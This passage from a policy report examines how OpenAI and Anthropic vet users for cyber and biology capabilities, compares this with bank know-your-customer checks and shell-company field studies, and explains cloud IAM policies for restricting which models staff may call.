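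OpenAI also warned that these users might not get zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers. It was most concerned about customers who reached the model through another company's platform, because OpenAI then sees less about who is asking and why. It has since relaxed both limits. Verified customers can now use some of the models through Amazon Bedrock. Projects that use zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

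OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Red is open only to organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals. Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and a large contract doesn't guarantee a place.

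Individuals must also protect their accounts with a physical security key, a small device the user must have at login, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave 1 September 2026 as the starting date. OpenAI's guide later gave existing users until 1 October. OpenAI also switches off password login and standard email recovery, so a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

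### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started a verification programme in the spring for security professionals whose work its safeguards blocked. At first it had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers and added the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak describe the following tiers:

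| Tier | Who may apply | What they must show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and a separate approval | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
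| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | An identity or business check and a description of their security work | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Professional evidence and strict security controls | Penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users |

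Anthropic gives all three tiers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, and varies what the safeguards allow. OpenAI varies the models too. An independent researcher in Daybreak Blue gets no fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and must use an older model for blocked work. The same researcher in Defense Access can use Anthropic's newest Mythos model, though not to develop exploits. Price is less of an obstacle than it was in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

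Red Team Access depends most on professional standing. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Every organisation in the tier must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices.

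Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, but it is moving Glasswing's existing members into this tier without a new approval for current models. Anthropic had already set security requirements for the organisations it added in June, so they have had some vetting. Still, organisations that Anthropic picked in the spring don't have to prove they need the tier, as new applicants now do.

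Approval also comes with conditions on use. Anthropic requires data retention unless an organisation already has an exemption, and it wants people to be able to review automated warnings of misuse. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so only customers with an exemption can use the programme there. An organisation that exceeds its cap on users in Anthropic's API console loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the cap.

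### The same idea in biology

Anthropic opened access for biologists later and more narrowly than for security professionals. By August it had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. In September, R&D World described the program as invitation-only and for selected US organisations. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply through the program for access to Mythos 5.2.

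OpenAI selects institutions instead of individual biologists. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for institutions with OpenAI service agreements, and the company weighs their biosafety and security controls. The application terms in *Trusted access for biology research*, also from OpenAI, limit use to legitimate research that an institution has authorised.

This is stricter than in cybersecurity, where both companies admit individuals. The difference has some justification, because an institution can supervise a laboratory and stop an experiment, whereas OpenAI can't monitor lab work by checking someone's passport. But it excludes competent biologists who work alone or for a small company without an agreement.

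### Invitation, objective criteria or credentials

Choosing users by invitation is fast and lets a provider give its first few places to those who can protect the most people. But it doesn't scale. When Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Invitation also favours organisations the provider already knows.

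Objective criteria, such as a valid identity document and a security key, give an unknown researcher the same chance as a famous one and let a provider process thousands of applications. But an identity check is little help in predicting what someone will do, so it works mainly by making users easier to trace and ban. OpenAI's decisions aren't purely objective, because it also considers the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

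Automated checks can fail and leave applicants little recourse. OpenAI tells people who fail verification that its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. After finding a technical fault in its process, OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue users and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success. It apologised but didn't say how many people lost access.

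Professional credentials give better evidence of a legitimate career. A certificate in offensive security proves that its holder can break into systems, but the most dangerous applicants can do that too. A CVE credit is more reassuring because it usually means that the person found a flaw and reported it. However, credentials take time and money to earn, so a rule that relies on them favours established firms. Anthropic requires an identity check for defensive work and asks for professional evidence only from those who want help with attacks, which seems sensible.

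Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though it says high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, but one early case is weak evidence of current waiting times. Neither company's guide gives the number of applicants, the share refused or the actual waiting times. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the rules turn away attackers or mostly small defenders with poor paperwork.

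### Who is left out

Hospitals, water utilities and ports are among the defenders with the most to lose, but many couldn't use Mythos well if they had it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that such organisations lack the staff and money to turn a model into better security, and that security companies have little incentive to build products for them. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools and send engineers to install them, as the United States did on a larger scale to speed up the development and distribution of Covid-19 vaccines.

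For these organisations, a security contractor's terms of access to a model can matter more than whether the organisations themselves qualify. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access in products or services for outside customers, and directs companies that want this to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires a second approval for such uses. It now accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude on a customer's behalf, and from makers of defensive products in which the customer can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic's limits reduce the risk of misuse but leave small organisations dependent on the firms it approves.

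They can also do more with the public models than they could in the spring. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that since September anyone has been able to use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source projects, partly for patching, where the May and September figures show the greatest need.

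Independent researchers can get into the lower tiers but not the tiers for offensive work. A freelance penetration tester would have to apply to Anthropic as a firm. If the firm had no accreditation, FIRST membership or credited discovery in its name, it would need a second certified tester and at least a year in business. Some excellent researchers will not qualify. The rule is easier to defend for exploit writing, where Mythos adds most to an attacker's abilities, than it would be for finding flaws.

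Foreign institutions have had the least reliable access. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing group consisted largely of large US firms, although people in many countries maintain software that the whole world depends on. After the US government lifted its June export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations. In September, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it sought approval to include others.

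Applicants abroad also face the companies' own rules. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether applicants' governments could force them to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are relevant, but a hospital has little control over its country's laws.

Another objection is that AI companies are choosing the winners in the security industry. Axios calls OpenAI and Anthropic "kingmakers" because a security company's success now depends partly on which models it can use. Admission has become a selling point, as *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) shows for one security vendor. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own code scanners, so some of the companies they vet may be competitors. This doesn't prove that either has unfairly refused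 a rival, but an outsider would struggle to detect it if one had.

An independent gatekeeper would reduce this conflict of interest. Anthropic suggested when it launched Glasswing that a third-party body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose a federal programme in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* because the companies' schemes are too limited. Either would take time to set up, and a federal programme might do little for defenders abroad. In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many applicants they refuse, by size and country, and let someone outside the sales and product teams hear appeals.

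## Checking who the customer is

A provider that lets only professional testing firms use its models to write exploits has to check whether an applicant is one. Banks have had a similar problem for decades, and AI companies have borrowed their procedure, called know your customer (KYC). The provider checks who a customer is, and who owns or controls them, before and during service.

### How a bank does it

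Suppose a newly registered trading company asks a US bank for an account. The bank works through six steps, most of which Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, trace to US laws against money laundering and terrorist financing:

1. Identification. The bank collects the company's legal name, address and registration number, and the names of the people who run it.
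2. Verification. It compares those details with identity documents and official registers.
3. Beneficial ownership. It looks for the real people behind the company. A US Treasury rule counts anyone who has substantial control of a company or at least a 25% stake in it.
4. Sanctions screening. It searches for all these names on government lists of people and companies that it may not serve.
5. Risk rating. It judges how likely the customer is to launder money, and investigates riskier customers further.
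6. Monitoring. It watches for transactions that don't fit the company's stated business, and reports suspicious ones to the government.

US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and many banks ignored them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers who wanted to avoid attention split larger sums between days or accounts, which is known as structuring. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

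### Checking who rents computing power

Egan and Heim proposed a similar check for companies that rent out computing power for training AI models. It would apply only above a threshold, which they suggested setting at the number of operations it took to train a model like GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can tell when a customer is nearing the threshold without reading its data. The customer would then have to name its directors and beneficial owners and describe its project. The cloud company would report high-risk customers to the government, such as one on a sanctions list or one that wants far more computing power than the best current models need.

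The project description is the weak point because, as Egan and Heim concede, a cloud company can't easily verify it. Training a model and running one both take a lot of computing power, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the company to see a customer's data. Structuring is possible here too, since a developer could divide a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold and rent from several companies. Egan and Heim therefore want the companies to share information.

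*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that accredited auditors compare a customer's declared use with official records of its line of business. This would expose a furniture importer that claimed to want ten thousand chips for drug research, but a shell company with no real business of its own could pass by registering as a drug developer. The paper acknowledges this and proposes the check as one layer of enforcement, not as the main protection against determined adversaries.

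In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed making US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers, internet addresses and beneficial owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their servers, directly or through a reseller, to train a large AI model. The report would have included the planned dates, the computing power and the customer's security record. The government could then have ordered the company to close a dangerous customer's account. Much of this information would have come from the customers, and Allison and Triolo doubted it would be enough for officials to judge the risks.

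ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) objected that the public still knew little about the threat nearly a decade after the United States first declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) pointed out that most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, for which a compliance department is a heavier burden than it is for Amazon. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance.

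The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

In November 2026 the department instead used its power over chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these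 places. The bureau had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule is narrower than the 2024 proposal because it targets large customers from a few countries instead of every foreigner with a cloud account. The bureau also made KYC a condition of individual licences for some chip exports to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

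### Checking who calls a finished model

None of this lets Anthropic identify who is using Claude. Egan and Heim deliberately left out the computing power used to run finished models. A threshold would help little there anyway, since a person asking for help with a pathogen may need only a few cents' worth of computing. They also acknowledge that some less advanced models, including AI tools for drug discovery, raise concerns about biochemical weapons but need too little computing power to reach any sensible threshold. For such models, the check has to happen when someone asks to use the model, and it works only if the developer has kept the weights private.

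*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and approved uses. A provider could also restrict a user who often sets off its safety monitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the idea to biology, where virologists who study pathogens could get access to dual-use capabilities after verification. For the riskiest models, Ee and colleagues would add background checks on named staff and allow access only from secured terminals in controlled buildings.

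A model provider has a large advantage over a cloud company in the sixth step, monitoring, because it receives the customer's actual requests, while a cloud company mostly sees chip-hours. Unless the provider has agreed to store nothing, it can compare those requests with what the customer said when applying. If a customer applied to test hospital software and then asks about gas pipelines, the provider has a reason to contact them.

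### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may see a verification prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera, because the system may ask for a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation also needs its legal name, address and registration number. A company called Persona Identities carries out the check and doesn't accept scans, student cards, temporary paper IDs or government-issued digital driving licences.

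OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* has similar rules on documents. For businesses, OpenAI may also ask for a tax number and compare the application with official registration or tax records. An individual can verify only one account or organisation. People who fail verification keep the access they already had.

Of a bank's six steps, both companies do the first two and monitor what customers do afterwards. OpenAI also mentions "compliance or risk screening" for businesses. On its help page, neither company tells ordinary applicants to name the people who own their business, although a bank would normally want to know.

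Honest people can fail an identity check for trivial reasons. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account under an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked the verification page. The developer then changed the account name to match a passport but couldn't try again, and support replied with what looked like automated messages. One person's report can't show how often such failures happen, but millions of people have names written in two scripts.

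### Ownership, nationality and real names

Enforcing Anthropic's ban on companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, such as China, requires tracing ownership through intermediate companies, a step that its help page leaves out. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the Dublin firm, which is below the 50% limit. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the Dublin firm, so the ban would apply under a test based on control. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such stakes, but its broader clause on companies whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region probably covers the Dublin firm.

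Anthropic can't tell who owns a customer from its registration number. Someone at Anthropic has to trace the owners through foreign registers or trust what the customer says. Ownership tests also don't cover the nationality of the person using the model, which Anthropic had no way to check when the US government imposed its export controls in June 2026.

Since January 2023, Article 9 of China's "deep synthesis" provisions has required providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or a company's registration code. The term "deep synthesis" covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers may not let unverified users publish through the service. The check is light for most people because Chinese phone companies already register numbers under real names. It applies to ordinary users of ordinary models, while Anthropic and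 OpenAI ask for ID only in some cases. Identity records can help police find a poisoner, but a government can also use them to find its critics.

### What a screening error rate means

Most applicants to any large programme are honest, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of them harms many people. In a hypothetical programme with 100,000 applicants, 100 are malicious. Screening catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. The programme admits 20 malicious users and turns away 4,995 honest people. Of the 5,075 people it rejects, only about one in 63 is malicious.

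The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Malicious users admitted | Honest applicants rejected | Honest applicants rejected for each malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 4,995 | 62 |
| Only 10 applicants are malicious | 2 | About 5,000 | 625 |
| 1,000 applicants are malicious | 200 | 4,950 | 6 |
| Screening wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants | 20 | 999 | 12 |
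| Screening catches 95% but wrongly rejects 15% | 5 | 14,985 | 158 |
| Screening catches only 20% | 80 | 4,995 | 250 |

The share of malicious applicants is the number in this table that matters most and that a provider is least likely to know. A programme for writing exploits probably attracts a higher share than one for summarising contracts, which is a reason to put the strict checks on exploit writing.

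The table's figures are for one application per person. If a malicious applicant has a 20% chance of getting through and each attempt is independent, three attempts raise the chance to 49% and ten raise it to 89%. OpenAI's limit of one account per person is therefore more useful than it looks, provided that people can't easily get somebody else's documents. Retries also help honest applicants if the errors are random, in which case one retry would cut the 4,995 wrongful rejections to about 250. But retries won't help people who are rejected because the system can't match a Chinese name with an English one, if it has that problem.

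Stopping 80% of malicious users also doesn't always remove 80% of the risk. Suppose 100 malicious users each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a particular catastrophe. Stopping 80 of them cuts the risk of that catastrophe from 9.5% to 2.0%, or by roughly four-fifths. If each has a one in 20 chance instead, the risk falls only from 99% to 64%. The 20 who get in may well be more capable than the 80 who don't.

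### Field tests with shell companies

The best evidence on how screening works in practice comes from researchers who posed as bad customers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for clients. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, asked for confidentiality and asked which identity documents the firm would need. International rules require these firms to be able to identify each company's real owner. The study counted a firm as compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

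Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. One firm offered an anonymous company, for an extra $25, to a customer with the profile of a terrorist financier.

The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could measure how firms responded to risk. The low-risk customers came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. The corruption profile was a consultant in government procurement from a country such as Uzbekistan, and the terrorism profile was a citizen of a country such as Yemen who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Outside the main US sample, the firms responded as follows:

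| Customer | Offered a company without any ID | Asked for certified ID | Didn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Mentioned legal penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Firms asked the riskier customers for certified ID less often, although the rules call for more proof from them. Firms did some of their screening by not replying, since they ignored the two risky profiles more often than the low-risk one. Findley and colleagues found that most of the firms that didn't reply also ignored a harmless follow-up question, but that can't explain why the risky emails got fewer replies. They also write that demands for certified ID fell "precipitously" when the customer offered to pay extra. The table shows a drop of less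 than five percentage points, and firms also offered these customers a company without ID less often, so the evidence that money corrupts these firms is weaker than the summary suggests.

Almost 95% of single approaches by the customer with the terrorism profile failed to get an anonymous company, which is better than the 80% in the invented programme. This didn't matter much, because the customer could ask thousands of firms. A terrorist would need about 18 emails to get a company, and the corrupt official about 11. Only a few companies offer frontier models, so a malicious user can't shop around in the same way, but they can still try again with other people's documents.

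Tighter laws on company ownership may not have improved identity checks. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments had tightened these laws. They found that 10% of approaches led to an offer without ID, compared with 8.7% in the first round. Full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because the second group of firms was different from the first.

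The study also describes a problem with verifying businesses against official registers. Britain lets anyone look up a company's owners, but at the time of the study, companies could list owners without providing proof. One entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. A match with such a register confirms that a company exists, but not who controls it.

Banks did little better at telling customers apart. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks' responses barely varied with a company's risk or with how much money was on offer. The researchers think banks may simply follow habits and routines. The president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, has similarly complained about staff who fill in forms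 correctly without looking at the real risks.

In the first experiment, company formation firms almost always asked for ID in several countries that regulate them. In the main US sample, where the trade was largely unregulated, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for none. Telling firms about the rules made little difference. Together with the Bank of Boston case, this suggests that KYC works when someone checks that firms are carrying it out.

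The results apply only partly to AI companies. Automated checks request a passport every time, so the crudest failure in these experiments, not asking for one, is unlikely at Anthropic or OpenAI. The tests also measured whether firms asked for documents, not whether they would have spotted a forgery. But the trusted access programmes also depend on judging an applicant's description of their work, and banks and company formation firms judged risk badly. With the AI companies' consent, an outside group could test them in the same way by sending applications that differ only in how risky the applicant looks.

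### What a verified name leaves out

Many dangerous people have valid passports and no criminal record, and an honest researcher can lose a job, run into debt or change sides after passing every check. Only the monitoring step can detect these cases.

A borrowed account is harder to detect. A live selfie shows that the right person was holding the phone on the day of the check, but not who sends requests a month later. By then the account holder may have given the login to a cousin, sold it, or built a website that passes strangers' questions to the model. A physical security key protects against thieves but not against an owner who lends it out. The problem is worse with business accounts, because one employee's ID can cover a whole team. Networks of false accounts create the same problem on a larger scale.

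Identity checks still deter some people. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a person who loses access for misuse must pass verification again before another attempt. Instead of just a new email address, a banned user then needs another person's face and documents, or a willing accomplice who risks being traced. That should stop most people acting on impulse, but it should stop organised groups much less often. If a group uses stolen documents, tracing the account leads to the victim of the theft.

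### The price of checking

The direct cost of an automated document check is small. Wybitul cites a 2024 price of $2 per check from the payments company Stripe. At that price, screening the 100,000 hypothetical applicants would cost $200,000, or $2,500 for each malicious applicant stopped. If only 10 were malicious, the cost would be $25,000 for each one stopped. Either amount is tiny compared with the cost of a cyberattack on a hospital. But tracing a company's owners through three countries, or phoning a client to confirm a penetration test, takes hours of skilled work, so the cost rises most for applicants who want the most dangerous capabilities.

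Identity checks also exclude some customers and put others off. People whose only government ID is digital, expired or on temporary paper can't pass Anthropic's check, and OpenAI accepts documents only from the countries on its list. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some Claude users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes.

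Anthropic says that it uses the data only to confirm who people are, doesn't train models on it and shares it only with its fraud prevention partners unless the law requires more. Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. A thief who breaks into Anthropic's own systems therefore won't find the images there. But a leak at Persona could expose many people's passports and faces, and a person can't replace a face as they would a password.

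To check age, Anthropic uses a method that keeps much less information. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that another company, Yoti, deletes the selfie and documents as soon as it has checked them and sends Anthropic only a pass or fail. The same method could confirm that someone has a security certificate or lives in a supported country. It would protect people far better if Yoti or Anthropic suffered a breach, but if someone used an account to carry out an attack, nobody could use the check to find out who it was. A provider that wants to trace its users has to make sure somebody keeps their names, which is easier to justify for the few thousand people who want help writing exploits than for everyone who uses a chatbot.

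## Enforcing the rule in cloud systems

After a provider accepts a company as a customer, the company still has to decide which of its staff and programs may call which model. On a cloud platform, it does this through identity and access management (IAM), the system that controls which accounts may perform which actions on which resources. A typical rule might let the contracts team call a cheap model but not an expensive one, or stop everyone from sending client files to an AI developer the company's lawyers haven't approved.

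### Permission to call a model on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock used to require an administrator to switch on each model before anyone in an account could call it. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that accounts now automatically get the models in their region (a group of data centres in one area, such as Northern Virginia). Policies that controlled the old switch no longer have any effect. A company that kept a model from its staff by never switching it on now needs an IAM policy to do so. Anthropic's models still require a form before first use, but a company can complete it once for all its accounts.

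Each statement in an IAM policy allows or denies particular actions on particular resources. The basic action for calling a model is `bedrock:InvokeModel`. Denying it also blocks Converse, another way to call the same models, because Converse depends on it. The sample denial in AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* separately lists batch jobs, in which a customer submits many prompts at once. Some of AWS's other samples omit them, so an administrator who copies one should test whether the policy blocks batch jobs.

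The resource is the model, and its full name looks like `arn:aws:bedrock:*::foundation-model/amazon.nova-lite-v1:0`. The asterisk covers every region, and the part after the slash is the model identifier. Asterisks also work inside the identifier, so `anthropic.*` covers every model from Anthropic, including those it hasn't released yet.

Administrators often attach policies to a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. A service control policy (SCP) limits what any role may do in all the accounts of an organisation or one branch of it. A company can also attach a policy to the private network connection between its servers and Bedrock. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* warns that only this network policy applies if the caller belongs to an outside account, because an SCP covers only the organisation's own accounts.

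### One rule and three requests

Suppose a company wants its contracts team to use Amazon's Nova Lite but not Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team administrator has carelessly given the team's role permission to call every model from Amazon and Anthropic. Head office has attached an SCP to all accounts that denies calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and permits everything else. When a request arrives, AWS (2025) evaluates it in roughly this order:

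1. Default denial. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. The exception is the account's root user, the owner's login, which starts with full access.
2. Explicit denial. AWS looks through every policy that applies to the request. If one statement denies it, AWS refuses and stops there.
3. Organisation-wide permission. The SCPs must allow the request, though this doesn't grant anything by itself.
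4. The role's own permission. A policy attached to the role must also allow the request.

Some companies add further policies that narrow a role or a single session, and AWS checks those too. Without them, three requests from the contracts team would go as follows:

| Model requested | Does any policy deny it? | Does the SCP allow it? | Does the role's policy allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
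| Nova Lite | No | Yes | Yes | The model answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Refused |
| A DeepSeek model | No | Yes | No | Refused |

The request to Claude fails even though the team's own policy allows it, and the team's administrator can't change that by adding anything to the role. The request to DeepSeek fails only because nobody has allowed it, so the administrator could quickly fix it.

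The error message shows which of these has happened, so staff can at least tell which administrator to ask. Classmethod's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment* describes a request that AWS refused "with an explicit deny in a service control policy", so only the people who manage the organisation's policies could help. Braintrust's help pages reproduce a different message, which says that "no identity-based policy allows" the action. This means the role lacks a permission.

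The company should still narrow the role's policy to Nova Lite. Claude would then stay blocked if someone deleted the SCP by mistake.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

According to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*, anyone with permission to use Google's AI platform can use every model in its catalogue until an administrator sets a policy. The policy applies equally to everyone in the organisation, folder or project it covers. To restrict only the contracts team, the company has to give the team its own project and attach the policy there.

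An entry in Google's policy names one model and one action, which can be `predict` (calling the model), `deploy` or `tune`. If an administrator denies only `tune` for Gemini 3.5 Flash, people can still call it. A denial normally takes precedence, as on AWS, but an administrator can set a project's policy to override the policies above it. The project can then use a model that its parent folder denies. A company that wants a firm central ban has to limit who can set these overrides.

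Customers of Microsoft Foundry create a named deployment of a model and then send requests to it. Microsoft's documentation describes a built-in policy that checks the model against an approved list when someone tries to create the deployment. If the model isn't on the list and the administrator has set the policy's effect to "Deny", the attempt fails. If the effect is "Audit", the attempt succeeds and is only recorded in a compliance report, where it can take up to 24 hours to appear.

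Removing a model from Microsoft's list doesn't shut down the deployments that already use it, so a company could still be using a model days after banning it. Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy* explains that the system flags these deployments and leaves an administrator to change or delete them.

Companies that buy directly from a provider depend on the provider's own settings. With OpenAI's project permissions, a company can give each team a project and choose which models that project can use. One of Bedrock's two endpoints (the addresses programs send requests to) offers similar divisions, called Projects for OpenAI-style software and Workspaces for Anthropic's. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* describes them as a way to isolate workloads and track costs. Any such arrangement works only if team members can't create a new project or use a key from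 someone else's project.

### Allowing some models or blocking others

A company can list the models that staff may call and block the rest, or use a block list, which forbids certain models and leaves the rest open. Under a block list, every role with broad Bedrock permissions can call a new model as soon as AWS adds it. AWS considers block lists impractical because someone would have to keep adding new models to them, and it recommends denying everything except approved models.

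If an administrator reviews new models once a month, a block list can leave an unsuitable model available for a month, which puts the company at risk. An allow list can keep staff from using a useful model for just as long, which inconveniences them. The allow list is clearly better for contracts full of client secrets, but a research team that compares new models on public data might reasonably prefer a block list.

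Allowing every model from a trusted developer also approves models the developer has not yet released. For example, a company that allowed `anthropic.*` in 2025 approved Claude Fable 5 before its release. Many administrators will still be tempted by this compromise because it saves work.

Long lists also run into technical limits. An SCP can hold 5,120 characters, and the full resource name of a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes about 80 of them, so one policy can list roughly 60 models individually. Google allows 500 entries but doesn't let a company allow or deny a whole group, such as all third-party models. A company that listed calling and tuning separately for each model would run out of entries at 250 models.

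An allow list can also block more than its author intended. One of AWS's samples denies every Bedrock action on anything except Amazon's Nova models. As written, it would also stop people from managing Bedrock's other resources, such as content filters. The sample in *Implementing least privilege access* denies only the actions that call a model, so it is safer to copy.

### Gateways

Companies that use several clouds and providers would have to maintain the same rule in several formats. Some instead put a gateway between their teams and the providers, a server that holds the company's real credentials for Bedrock, OpenAI and any other service, and issues each team a key that works only at the gateway. When the contracts team sends a request, the gateway looks up the team's key, checks that the requested model is on the team's list and forwards the request with the company's credentials.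 The company can cancel one team's key without affecting the others, and it can cap each team's spending.

A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it, so the company has to close the other routes. On Bedrock, it can give the gateway's role permission to call models and use a service control policy (SCP) to deny everyone else that permission. On other platforms, it needs an equivalent rule.

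Bedrock customers can also force calls through one approved path without running a gateway. AWS re:Post's *Enforce Amazon Bedrock Usage Through Tagged Application Inference Profiles Using SCPs* does this with application inference profiles. A company creates each profile to point to a model and labels it with, for example, a team and a cost centre. The labels are meant for charging each team for what it uses, but the policy that requires these profiles also stops people from calling models directly. The policy has to check whether a call came through one of the company's profiles. Denying access to every model would block the profiles too, because they call the underlying models. Teams also need their profiles before the policy takes effect, or everyone loses access to Bedrock at once.

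Gateways also have drawbacks. The cloud's log records the gateway as the caller of every request, so only the gateway's own log shows which team made it. Anyone who breaks into the gateway gets access to every model that any team may use. Many gateways can also switch to a substitute model when the first is busy. Unless the gateway checks the substitute against the team's list too, the contracts team could use Claude without asking for it.

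### Configuration errors and how to find them

If a policy is too strict, people complain within hours. If it is too loose, their requests succeed and nobody complains, so an administrator has to look for the gap. Microsoft recommends trying to deploy a model that isn't on the approved list and then one that is. The same test, with calls instead of deployments, works on any platform:

| Error | What goes wrong | Test or log entry that reveals it |
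|---|---|---|
| Wildcard | The policy allows models that nobody has reviewed | Call a newly released model under the restricted role |
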